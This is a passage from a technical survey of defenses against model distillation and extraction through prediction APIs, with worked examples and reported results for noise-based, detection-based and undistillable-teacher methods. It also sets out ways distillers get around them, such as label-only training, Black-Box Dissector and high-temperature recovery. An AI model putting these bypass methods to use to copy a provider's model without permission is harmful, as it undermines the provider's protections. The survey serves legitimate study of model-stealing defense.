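| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) | Yes, but OpenAI will shut them down on January 14, 2027 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |

Libon and colleagues attribute such restrictions to the risk of extraction. There may be other reasons too, since OpenAI's guides don't explain the change, and the same models also stopped accepting a custom temperature. But removing the temperature setting closes another possible leak. Carlini and colleagues had warned that a caller who can set it freely might be able to infer logits from a series of queries.

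None of these changes affects the text, so a distiller who sends 10,000 prompts and gets back 1,000 tokens for each still has 10 million sampled labels to train on. Allouah and colleagues measured gains from training on only the text of commercial reasoning traces.

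## Can altered probabilities mislead a model trained on them?

A provider can deliberately return wrong probabilities instead of just rounding or hiding the true ones. Many customers use only the top label, but a student model trains on all the returned probabilities, so some changes should hurt the student more than the customer.

Researchers usually measure the size of a change by the *L1 distance* between the true probabilities $p$ and the altered ones $\tilde p$:

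$$\|\tilde p - p\|_1 = \sum_i |\tilde p_i - p_i|$$

Moving 0.2 of probability from cat to truck changes each of the two probabilities by 0.2, so the distance is 0.4. The distance reaches its maximum of 2 when the API puts all the probability on classes to which the teacher assigns zero probability.

### Noise that keeps the top label

The first of these defenses lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, call it the *reverse sigmoid*:

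$$\tilde p_i = \alpha\left[\,p_i - \beta\left(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(p_i)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Here $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, and its inverse $s^{-1}$ gives the log-odds. The provider sets the strength $\beta$ and the shape $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In an invented example with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the teacher gives a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for truck. The log-odds of 0.70 are 0.847. Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives 0.169, whose sigmoid is 0.542. This is 0.042 above 0.5, so the formula subtracts 0.042 from 0.70 and leaves 0.658. The same calculation raises dog to 0.269 and truck to 0.208. Dividing all three values by their total, 1.135, gives the second row of this table. The last two rows show the same calculation for a much clearer photograph.

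| | Cat | Dog | Truck | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear photo, true | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Unclear photo, altered | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Clear photo, true | 0.990 | 0.008 | 0.002 | |
| Clear photo, altered | 0.603 | 0.180 | 0.216 | 0.77 |

Both photos are still classified as cats. But the distiller can barely tell the clear photo from the unclear one, and truck now ranks above dog for the clear photo, so the student wrongly learns that this cat looks more like a truck than like a dog. The noise is also hard to subtract because different true values can produce the same altered value. With these settings, 0.002 and 0.213 both become 0.278 before rescaling.

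Lee and colleagues let the distiller make 19,200 queries and measured how often the student then agreed with the teacher. On MNIST, altering the probabilities lowered agreement from 93% to 68%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed at 99%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered agreement from 82% to 40% and the teacher's accuracy from 75% to 73%. Students trained on the altered probabilities reached 68% accuracy on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10.

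These results required very large changes to the probabilities. On MNIST, each class's probability moved by 0.17 on average, which adds up to an L1 distance of about 1.7 across the ten classes, out of a possible 2. (The value printed for CIFAR-10, 0.48 per class, must be wrong because it implies a distance of 4.8.) When Mazeika and colleagues later limited the same noise to a distance of 0.5, it had almost no effect, and the student's error on CIFAR-10 was 9.3% instead of 9.0%.

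### Why keeping the label limits the protection

If a defense never changes the top label, a distiller can keep that label and discard the altered probabilities, which leaves exactly what a label-only API would return. Any student that can learn from a label-only API can therefore learn just as well from the defended one, however much noise the defense adds. At best, a label-preserving defense makes the probabilities useless to the distiller, which the provider could also achieve by not returning them.

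Lee and colleagues accept this limit and set out to force the distiller down to it. They also tried other ways around the noise on CIFAR-10:

| What the distiller did | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|
| Trained on the noisy probabilities as received | 40% |
| Built the same noise formula into the student | 10% |
| Trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy | 18% |
| Trained a second network to undo the noise | 22% |
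| Kept only the top label | 78% |

A distiller who discarded the noise and trained only on labels scored 78%, 4 points below the 82% reached with undefended probabilities. Reaching 78% took 19,200 queries with labels, but only 4,800 with undefended probabilities. On MNIST, the distiller needed about 64 times as many images with labels as with undefended probabilities.

How much protection this leaves depends on the classifier. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) measured how much accuracy students lose when they train on labels instead of undefended probabilities. The loss was 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and as much as 23.4 points on CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Label-preserving noise therefore gives the provider of a ten-class model almost no protection against a distiller who trains on the labels alone.

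A distiller may do better still by learning to undo the noise. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the second network trained on 16,670 pairs of true and noisy answers. It recovered some of the lost information, but a student trained on its output did worse than one trained directly on the noisy answers. A real distiller never sees the true answers, but one who knows or can guess the defense can make similar pairs by applying it to their own classifier. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack of this kind, which tries to restore the clean probabilities before the student trains on them. Where that works, the distiller recovers more than the label, so the provider can hope for at most the protection that label-only output gives and can't count on getting that much.

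### Turning the student's gradient

To protect a model beyond this limit, a provider has to let some top labels change. This lowers accuracy, so the provider should choose the changes that most harm a student model. Orekondy and colleagues choose them by working out how each answer would affect the student's training.

For every class $k$ there is a direction $g_k$ in which the student's parameters would have to move to make that class more likely. A training step on one image adds up these directions, weighted by the probabilities in the label, which gives $\sum_k p_k g_k$. If $G$ is the table with one row $g_k$ per class, this sum is $G^\top p$. The provider looks for altered probabilities that turn the step as far as possible from its true direction:

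$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \left\| \frac{G^\top \tilde p}{\|G^\top \tilde p\|} - \frac{G^\top p}{\|G^\top p\|} \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde p - p\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions, so a larger value means a larger angle. The limit $\epsilon$ protects the customer. The provider doesn't have the student, so it calculates $G$ from a proxy student, and a proxy with random, untrained parameters worked best. Because an exact solution is hard to find, the paper tests each class in turn, picks the one that would turn the step furthest if it had all the probability, and moves from $p$ toward that class until the L1 distance from $p$ reaches $\epsilon$.

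The unclear photo from above is small enough to do by hand. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.4$, the untrained proxy gives each class a probability of 1/3, and the student's only parameters are its three logits. The training step is then the label minus the student's probabilities:

$$(0.70, 0.20, 0.10) - (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) = (0.37, -0.13, -0.23)$$

A label of pure cat would turn this step by 9°, pure dog by 111° and pure truck by 129°, so the provider shifts the probabilities toward truck. The L1 distance from the true probabilities to pure truck is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.8. A budget of 0.4 allows a shift of 22% of that distance, which gives (0.54, 0.16, 0.30). The top label is still cat, but the student's step is now about 30° off the correct direction.

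Orekondy and colleagues tested altered probabilities against distillers with 50,000 queries. On MNIST, the student's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the teacher's fell by less than a point from 99.4%. On CUB200, the student's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the teacher's fell by 2 points from 80.4%. Their method changed the probabilities less than earlier methods did, but the changes were still large. Bringing the MNIST student below 80% took an L1 distance of 0.95, compared with about 1.5 for the reverse sigmoid or random noise.

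The student still learns, because a turned step usually goes partly in the right direction. A step has to turn by more than 90° to make the student worse. On CIFAR-10, the average angle was about 25° at distances close to 1, even when the provider used the student's actual parameters in its calculation. The average passed 90° only at the maximum distance of 2, where the answers are useless to everybody.

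The distiller's best response is again to train on the top labels alone. Against a version of Orekondy and colleagues' defense that never changes the top label, this at best recovered all of the lost accuracy. Against the full version on CIFAR-10, it left the student 9 points below a student of the undefended teacher, because some of the labels were wrong. Changing the student's architecture or sending each image several times helped the distiller less than training on labels alone.

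The defense is also slow, because calculating $G$ takes a separate pass through the proxy for each class. The time per answer rose from 2 to 9 milliseconds with ten classes, and from 5 to 816 milliseconds with 256 classes.

### Steering the gradient more cheaply

Mazeika and colleagues replaced the angle with a target. The provider chooses a direction $z$ in which it wants to push the student and solves

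$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \langle G^\top \tilde p,\ z\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde p - p\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two directions are similar. This problem is much easier because the expression equals $\sum_k \tilde p_k c_k$, where $c_k$, the inner product of $g_k$ and $z$, is a fixed score that measures how far class $k$ pushes the student toward the target. The paper proves that the best solution is to give the highest-scoring class up to $\epsilon/2$ more probability and take it from the lowest-scoring classes first. Computing all the scores takes about as much computation as three extra runs of the proxy, however many classes there are. On CUB200, this method took 0.42 seconds per answer, compared with 2.66 seconds for prediction poisoning.

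In the worked example, suppose the target is the exact opposite of the true step. The scores are then −0.37 for cat, 0.13 for dog and 0.23 for truck, so the provider moves 0.2 from cat to truck. Here are the three methods on the same photo:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | L1 distance | Step turned by | Progress left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0° | 100% |
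| Reverse sigmoid | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.8° | 67% |
| Prediction poisoning | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 30.5° | 53% |
| Gradient redirection | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 28.1° | 42% |

The last column shows roughly how much a small step still reduces the student's error on the true probabilities, compared with an undefended step. On this photo, the reverse sigmoid mostly shortens the step and hardly changes its direction. Gradient redirection changes the direction slightly less than prediction poisoning does, but the resulting step reduces the error less for the same budget.

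If the altered probabilities for each image push the student against the step it would otherwise take on that image, the pushes from different images can point in opposite directions and cancel out. Mazeika and colleagues got better results by pushing the student in the same arbitrary direction for every image, toward a small increase in all of its parameters.

They also trained the proxy student on the distiller's own queries and stopped the training early. This gave a stronger defense than an untrained proxy, but it assumes that the provider can collect the queries before answering them. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that a system built to make predictions may not have the hardware to train a model. Their alternative needs no proxy and applies the reverse sigmoid only when the teacher's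 highest probability is above a threshold. They report that it produces answers 37 times faster than the best earlier defenses.

The next table shows results for gradient redirection when the distiller's images resemble the teacher's training data. Of the last three columns, the first two show results under a limit on the L1 distance, and the third shows results under a limit on the teacher's loss of accuracy.

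| Dataset | Teacher, undefended | Student, undefended | Student, distance 0.1 | Student, distance 0.5 | Student, teacher loses 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 90.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 64.5% | 63.5% | 55.9% | 56.6% |
| CUB200 | 81.4% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 44.4% | 45.9% |

For the same one-point loss, prediction poisoning left the students at 87.4%, 57.0% and 50.4% accuracy, so redirection is the better defense, though only barely on CIFAR-100. Changes at a distance of 0.1, small enough for most customers to ignore, lowered the student's accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Even at the stronger settings, the CIFAR-10 student is still a usable copy of its teacher.

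Keeping only the top label worked differently against this defense than against prediction poisoning. When Mazeika and colleagues tested it on the two CIFAR datasets with unrelated pictures, students trained on top labels did worse in most settings than students trained on the altered probabilities. The top-label students held up better when the provider used a strong setting of the defense. This is probably because mildly altered probabilities still contain more accurate information than a label alone. A distiller who doesn't know which approach will work better can train one student each way and keep the more accurate one.

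A provider could also choose the target $z$ so that the student learns a particular answer to a secret image, which could later serve as evidence of copying. Mazeika and colleagues did this successfully, but in their experiment the provider had full access to the student's parameters throughout training.

### Limiting information instead of misdirecting

Both gradient methods assume that the student trains directly on the altered probabilities. *ModelGuard* (Tang et al., 2024) instead considers a distiller who processes them before training. It treats the defense as a problem of limiting information, and seeks altered probabilities that reveal as little as possible about the true ones while staying within a given distance of them.

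Suppose the teacher gives one photo (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and another (0.70, 0.10, 0.20). If the API returns (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) for both, it changes each answer by an L1 distance of only 0.1, but no recovery network can tell from the answer alone whether the cat looked more like a dog or a truck. With the reverse sigmoid, however, a good enough network may be able to recover the original from patterns in the noise.

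As long as the top label survives, this approach doesn't escape the label-only limit either.

### Altering only suspicious answers

The defenses described so far alter the answers to every customer, not just the distiller, so they can harm the student only as far as customers will tolerate the changes. *Isolation and Induction* (2023), whose defense changes the teacher's parameters instead, notes that the reverse sigmoid fails against a distiller that copies only the labels, while prediction poisoning reduces accuracy for honest users. A provider that could recognize a distiller's queries could answer those with nonsense and answer the rest normally.

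Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, use the teacher's confidence for this. Many distillers lack suitable pictures and send unrelated ones, on which the teacher is usually less sure. The provider trains a second model $\hat f$ to give wrong answers and mixes the two:

$$\tilde p = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(p_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

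$p_{\max}$ is the teacher's highest probability, and $\tau$ is the threshold. With $\nu = 1000$, as in the paper, the formula switches abruptly from the wrong model's answer to the teacher's when $p_{\max}$ rises above $\tau$. If the threshold is 0.9, the clear photo from the first table has a $p_{\max}$ of 0.99 and gets its true answer. The unclear one has 0.70 and gets the wrong model's answer, say (0.02, 0.38, 0.60), at an L1 distance of 1.36 from the true one, even if an honest customer sent the photo.

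On Flowers-17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of flower, adaptive misinformation lowered the student's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. Both defenses lowered the teacher's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. The advantage depends on the dataset and on the pictures the distiller uses. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, where the teacher lost one point of accuracy, adaptive misinformation lowered the CUB200 student's accuracy by 23 points when the distiller used unrelated pictures and by 14 when it used similar ones. On CIFAR-10, the drop was 1 to 3 points with either kind of picture.

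A distiller could also train only on confident answers, since those are the true ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that this would take many more queries, because few of them would get a true answer. They add that the provider could make the false answers look equally confident, but they did not test either point.

### An attack that needs only labels

*Black-Box Dissector* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests both adaptive misinformation and prediction poisoning against a distiller who sees only top labels. The attack recovers some of what the missing probabilities would have shown. In one example, a bird classifier gives a picture 0.136 for Anna's hummingbird and 0.117 for common yellowthroat, but a label-only API returns just the hummingbird. The distiller proceeds as follows:

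1. Collect labels for a set of pictures and train a student on them.
2. Find the part of each picture that the student relies on for its answer, cover it with random pixels, and send some of the covered pictures to the API. If the label changes, the distiller has found a second class in the picture. If it doesn't, the student was looking at the wrong part, and training on both versions corrects it.
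3. Take new pictures, cover random parts of each one several times, and average the student's own answers. These averages serve as soft labels for the next round of training and need no queries.

The third step, in which the student trains partly on its own averaged predictions, mattered most against the defenses. Wrong answers from the API act like mislabeled training examples, and this step makes the student less likely to memorize them.

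The experiment used CIFAR-10, 30,000 queries and pictures from a large general collection. The ordinary distiller in the table used the *Knockoff Nets* method.

| Defense and setting | Teacher | Ordinary student | *Black-Box Dissector* student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 74.4% | 80.5% |
| Adaptive misinformation, $\tau = 0.7$ | 89.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% |
| Adaptive misinformation, $\tau = 0.9$ | 85.1% | 55.0% | 74.4% |
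| Prediction poisoning, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 91.6% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| Prediction poisoning, $\epsilon = 0.8$ | 89.5% | 58.0% | 79.2% |

The strongest settings look effective against an ordinary distiller, but less so against an adaptive one. In the last row, the adaptive distiller's student lost 1.3 points while the teacher lost 2.1, so the defense harmed the product more than the copy. With adaptive misinformation at 0.9, both lost about 6 points, though that student would have fallen to 61.8% without the third step.

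### Judging accounts instead of single queries

A long series of pictures from one account is better evidence about the sender than a single unclear picture. *QUEEN* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by having the provider track how revealing the queries are and, once they pass a limit, return probabilities meant to reverse the student's gradient.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, compare an account's recent queries with the teacher's training data. The comparison uses *features*, the list of numbers the teacher computes for an image just before it picks a class. For each class $c$, the provider stores the mean $\mu_c$ of the training images' features and their covariance $\Sigma_c$, which describes how they spread around the mean. It then groups the account's last $N$ queries by predicted class and calculates the same two quantities for each group, $\mu'_c$ and $\Sigma'_c$.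 The distance for one class is

$$d_c = \|\mu_c - \mu'_c\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_c + \Sigma'_c - 2(\Sigma_c \Sigma'_c)^{1/2}\right]$$

The first term compares the centers of the two groups and the second compares their spread. The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries $n_c$ in each class:

$$S = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\, d_c$$

If the score is above a threshold, the API returns a random answer. Before the comparison, the provider shifts each query's features part of the way toward the centers of the classes to which the teacher assigns high probability, so that an honest customer whose images come from a different camera isn't flagged. The check uses only the last 16 or 32 queries and adds less than 5 milliseconds per query.

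| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, undefended → defended | 94.3% → 94.3% | 74.5% → 74.2% |
| Student trained on probabilities for unrelated pictures | 87.1% → 12.4% | 49.3% → 3.2% |
| Student trained on labels for generated pictures | 89.0% → 10.2% | 68.7% → 2.9% |

Random guessing would score 10% and 1%, so these students learned almost nothing. The method in the last row is Sanyal and colleagues' label-only attack. The label-only limit doesn't apply here because the defense changes the top label too, but only for accounts it flags. The change is far larger than any customer would accept. A random hard label for class $k$ has an L1 distance of $2(1-p_k)$ from the true answer, so calling the unclear cat a truck changes the answer by 1.8. For comparison, adaptive misinformation left the student in the second row at 77.2% on CIFAR-10.

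The defense depends on the distiller's pictures looking different from the training data. Mei and colleagues argue that a distiller with enough suitable pictures would have no reason to copy the model, because they could train their own. But those pictures may be unlabeled, and the API is a cheap way to label them. The distiller in *Caliber* had suitable pictures but no labels.

The detector can also flag honest customers. Mei and colleagues tested theirs on a distiller's CIFAR-100 pictures and on honest queries, which were photographs of the same kinds of objects as in CIFAR-10 but from another source. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the honest queries, the detector also accepted 5.7% of the distiller's. The defense would have given random answers to the other 5% of honest queries.

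To test an adaptive distiller, Mei and colleagues mixed 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 pictures evenly into the unrelated ones. The student reached 89.4% accuracy without the defense and 27.5% with it. They count this as a success because a student trained on the 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures alone scored 70.5%, so the distiller gained nothing by adding the others. But a sensible distiller would leave the unrelated pictures out and keep the 70.5%. The distiller could also spread queries over many accounts, though Mei and colleagues estimate that this would take thousands.

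## Can a teacher be trained so that students cannot learn from it?

Most of the defenses so far compute the teacher's true answer and then alter it, which adds computation to every query. A provider can instead train the teacher to produce probabilities that mislead a student. The API then returns whatever the model outputs, so the protection requires no extra computation. It also can't be bypassed by a customer who runs the model as a sealed program on their own machine.

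### The nasty teacher

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, call such a model a *nasty teacher*. They take a normally trained classifier, freeze it, and train a second network of the same architecture to name the right class while disagreeing with the first network about all the others. They measure the disagreement with the *KL divergence* between two sets of probabilities $a$ and $b$:

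$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_i a_i \log\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

It is zero when the two sets are equal and grows as they move apart. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the nasty teacher's loss is

$$L = -\log \tilde p_y \;-\; \omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\tilde p^{(\tau)}\,\|\,p^{(\tau)}\right)$$

$\tilde p$ stands for the nasty teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the frozen network's, and the superscript marks probabilities softened at temperature $\tau$. The first term is the ordinary hard-label loss, which keeps the teacher accurate. The minus sign before the second term rewards divergence, and $\omega$ sets the strength of that reward. The factor $\tau^2$ makes up for the weaker gradients that softened outputs produce. On CIFAR-100, the paper used $\omega = 0.005$ and $\tau = 20$, so the divergence has a weight of $\omega\tau^2 = 2$.

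The temperature lets the second term act on probabilities that are too small to affect accuracy. The clear cat photo from earlier had logits of 6, 1.2 and 0. Suppose a nasty teacher gives it 6, −12 and 3 instead:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $T = 1$ | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Nasty, $T = 1$ | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Original, $T = 5$ | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Nasty, $T = 5$ | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

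At $T = 1$ the two models give similar outputs, and the first term of the loss rises only from 0.01 to 0.05. But a student trained on outputs softened to $T = 5$, as is usual in distillation, learns that this cat looks a lot like a truck and nothing like a dog. The divergence rises from 0.10 at $T = 1$ to 0.23 at $T = 5$.

On CIFAR-100, the nasty version of a ResNet-18 classifier scored 77.42%, compared with 77.44% for the normal one. Students of the two teachers did very differently:

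| Student | Trained on labels alone | With the normal teacher | With the nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 69.1% | 73.1% | 3.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2% | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.4% | 79.0% | 74.8% |

The teacher never lost more than 2.6 points of accuracy in the paper's experiments. The damage to students grew with the temperature they used, but it was still there at $T = 1$.

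The first column of results shows that there was little to protect. These distillers already have the teacher's training pictures with the correct labels, and in training they give 90% of the weight to the teacher's outputs and 10% to the labels. Anyone whose student scores 3.5% will notice, drop the teacher and train on the labels alone, which gives 69.1%. The nasty teacher can therefore take away at most the four points that a normal teacher would have added for such a distiller.

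A nasty teacher can reduce the student's accuracy more when the distiller has no labeled pictures. When Ma and colleagues tested a distiller who had to generate all the pictures, the nasty teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 71.1% to 65.7%. But the nasty teacher's top label is as accurate as a normal teacher's, so a distiller can discard the other probabilities, as with the label-preserving noise in the previous section.

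### Students that recover

In *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, Kundu, Sun and colleagues (2021) began by testing whether the damage fades when one student teaches another, and found that it doesn't. A ResNet-18 trained on labels alone scored 77.6%. One distilled from a nasty teacher scored 72.5%, and a second ResNet-18 distilled from that student scored 71.0%.

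They then limited how much of the student the teacher can influence. Their *skeptical student* has an extra classifier attached partway through the network. Only the layers up to that point learn from the teacher's outputs, while the final classifier learns from the correct labels. The final classifier also passes its predictions back to a second extra classifier in the middle of the network. After training, the distiller removes the extra parts.

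With a nasty ResNet-18 as the teacher, this raised a MobileNetV2 student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 7.1% to 66.6%. The student reached 69.2% when trained on labels alone, so the distiller avoided the harm but gained nothing from the teacher. Some larger students did gain. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a skeptical ResNet-18 scored 65.8%, compared with 63.1% on labels alone.

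In one of the paper's most striking results, the skeptical student scored 79.9% on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary student scored 21.0% when the distiller had no data and saw only the nasty teacher's outputs. But the ordinary student scored only 22.1% with an undefended teacher, so nearly all of the gap comes from the better way of training without data and has little to do with nasty teachers.

Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, repaired the teacher's outputs instead of redesigning the student. Their simpler attack raises the temperature much further than usual, which shrinks the false peaks, and then mixes in the correct label $y$ to restore the peak for the right class:

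$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,\tilde p^{(\tau)}$$

In the example above, a temperature of 50 turns the nasty teacher's probabilities into 0.38, 0.26 and 0.36. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target becomes 0.69, 0.13 and 0.18. Truck still ranks above dog, but the gap is now small and cat clearly leads. The distiller can do this without the logits by raising each returned probability to the power 1/50 and rescaling.

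Their other attack reuses the defense's training method. The distiller trains a new network to classify correctly while diverging from the nasty teacher, then another that diverges from the new one, and so on, for up to four models in all. Each model has different false peaks, so averaging their outputs weakens the peaks that appear in only one model and keeps the similarities the models share.

These are the results on CIFAR-100 with a nasty ResNet-18 teacher:

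| Training method | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 68.9% | 71.4% |
| Normal teacher | 72.8% | 74.4% |
| Nasty teacher, ordinary distillation | 3.2% | 63.7% |
| Nasty teacher, skeptical student | 66.9% | 70.0% |
| Nasty teacher, high temperature plus label | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Nasty teacher, averaged models | 71.1% | 75.2% |

Both of Jandial and colleagues' attacks trained better students than labels alone did, so the students learned something from a teacher that was supposed to be useless. The high-temperature attack also worked when the distiller had the images but not their correct labels, raising ShuffleNetV2's accuracy from 64.4% to 74.2%. The averaging attack is weaker evidence of a leak because it requires labeled data to train extra networks, and the student may learn partly from those networks instead of the teacher. The extra networks can be smaller than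 the teacher, though. With only one, a small ShuffleNetV2, the ShuffleNetV2 student still reached 72.7%.

### Why a fixed distortion can be reversed

A nasty teacher distorts its answer for a given picture in the same way every time, and it changes the sizes of the probabilities without erasing them. In the example, the probability of dog falls to about 0.000000015 but still depends on the picture. As long as different original answers lead to different distorted ones, some function maps each distorted answer back to the original, and the distiller only has to approximate that function.

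One way to undo the distortion is to train a recovery network on pairs of clean and distorted outputs, as described earlier. The averaging attack doesn't need such pairs or any access to the original teacher. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the KL divergence between the nasty ResNet-18's outputs and the original teacher's from 14.6 to 5.8.

Jandial and colleagues also proposed a stronger defense in which the deployed teacher is one of the intermediate networks from their own attack, since these have more false peaks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a MobileNetV2 student's accuracy from 31.7% to 22.1%, but the teacher scored 93.0%, compared with 95.1% for the normal one. The defense is another fixed distortion, and they tested it only against ordinary distillation.

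### Giving the student less to learn

If a distortion can be reversed because the output still contains the original information, a provider can try removing that information. *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a *stingy teacher*, which keeps the logits of the $N$ most likely classes and sets the rest to minus infinity. The probabilities of those other classes are then exactly zero at every temperature. The provider can do this to any trained model without retraining it.

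Ma and colleagues argue that nasty teachers work because their outputs are sparse, with a few high values and almost nothing elsewhere. When a student softens a sparse output, the remaining classes get nearly equal probabilities. If a stingy teacher keeps only two classes for the clear cat photo, the probabilities at $T = 20$ are 0.56 for cat and 0.44 for dog, so the student learns that the picture is almost equally likely to be either.

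But the distiller chooses the temperature, and at $T = 1$ the same output is 0.992 and 0.008, which is a good label. The stingy teacher is in effect an API that returns only the top few probabilities, and that restriction hardly hindered the students in *Knockoff Nets*.

Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) tested both defenses in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*. They used a stricter definition, under which a teacher is distillable if any method can produce a student that beats the same network trained without the teacher. The comparison network trains on the correct labels with *label smoothing*, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all classes equally. For each teacher-student pair, they tried seven distillation methods and kept the best result.

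Neither nasty nor stingy teachers stopped students from learning. The best students of nasty teachers beat the comparison student by 0.1 to 1.5 points, and the best students of stingy teachers beat it by 0.02 to 0.75 points. The smallest margins mean little, because keeping the best of seven attempts favors the attack.

Their own defense trains the teacher to give nearly the same output for every picture of a class. If $q_x$ is the output for picture $x$ and $s_y$ is the average output over all pictures whose correct class is $y$, they measure the remaining variety by

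$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,s_y)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pictures. This is the *conditional mutual information* between the picture and the answer given the label, meaning what the answer reveals about the picture beyond its class. Take the two cat photos from the start, with probabilities of (0.51, 0.48, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.008, 0.002). Their average is about (0.75, 0.24, 0.01), and $I$ is 0.19. If the teacher returned that average for both photos, $I$ would be zero, and a student could no longer learn that one of the cats looks like a dog.

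A distiller could still magnify small remaining differences by changing the temperature, possibly by a different amount for each class. The training therefore minimizes the worst case:

$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \max_{T} I_T$$

$I_T$ is the same quantity after softening with temperatures $T$, one per class. The exact maximum is hard to compute, so the method samples temperatures at random at each step and gives the most revealing ones the most weight.

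This did not make the teachers less accurate. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 78.7% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and from 73.3% to 73.7% for a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. None of the seven methods produced a student that beat the comparison student, but the best students fell short by less than 0.3 points. In this test, the difference in student accuracy between a distillable teacher and an undistillable one can therefore be a few tenths of a point.

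"Undistillable" here means that the teacher's outputs are no more useful to a distiller than correct labels, which the distiller is assumed to have already. Someone with unlabeled pictures could still use the teacher to label them accurately. If this training worked perfectly, the teacher would return almost the same information as a label-only API, so customers could no longer tell from its scores whether a picture was clearly a cat or a doubtful case.

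### Language models: DOGe and learned transformations

A language model's API usually returns sampled text, so a change to the probabilities reaches the distiller only if it changes which tokens are sampled. This makes the change harder to reverse, because the distiller can't rescale probabilities they never see. It also limits the defense, because any change to the tokens affects customers too.

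DOGe, which Li, Tan and colleagues published in 2025, adapts the nasty teacher's two-part loss and retrains only the model's final layer, which turns the hidden state into logits. One part of the loss keeps the model good at its task. The other, as Allouah and colleagues describe it, maximizes the KL divergence from a proxy student, which replaces the nasty teacher's frozen original.

Dao and colleagues ran DOGe's official code while testing a defense of their own, and the result depended heavily on when they stopped training. Some runs left the teacher with about 31% accuracy. In the usable runs, the teacher scored 83% to 87% and the student 55% to 57%. On GSM8K, with ordinary sampling and no defense, the teacher averaged 89.4% and its student 57.5%. DOGe therefore lowered the teacher's accuracy by 2.5 to 6.4 points and the student's by at most 2.5. These numbers come from the developers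 of a competing method, though they tuned DOGe's main settings.

Fang and colleagues (2026) apply conditional mutual information to language models. According to Allouah and colleagues, they use it as the objective for learning a matrix that transforms the teacher's logits. If the matrix is fixed and invertible, anyone who knows it and obtains the complete transformed logits can recover the originals exactly, so the protection depends on the matrix discarding information or on the API hiding most of the logits. Neither DOGe's developers nor Fang and colleagues tested their defense against an adaptive distiller.

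*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) tunes language models with a training objective that makes a teacher easier to distill at a setting of −1 and harder at a setting of 1. The version of Qwen3-8B meant to be undistillable stayed within 0.03 of the original on all seven reported scores, which range from 0 to 1. Training the students required the teacher's token probabilities, so the results don't directly apply to an API that returns only text.

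### Adapters that try to keep the text fluent

Dao and colleagues leave the whole teacher frozen and add a small trainable network, an *adapter*, that corrects its logits. If $\tilde z$ is the teacher's original logits and $A(h)$ the adapter's correction for the hidden state $h$, the API samples from

$$z = \tilde z + \delta A(h)$$

The provider can change the strength $\delta$ from 0 to 1 at any time without retraining. DOGe has no such control.

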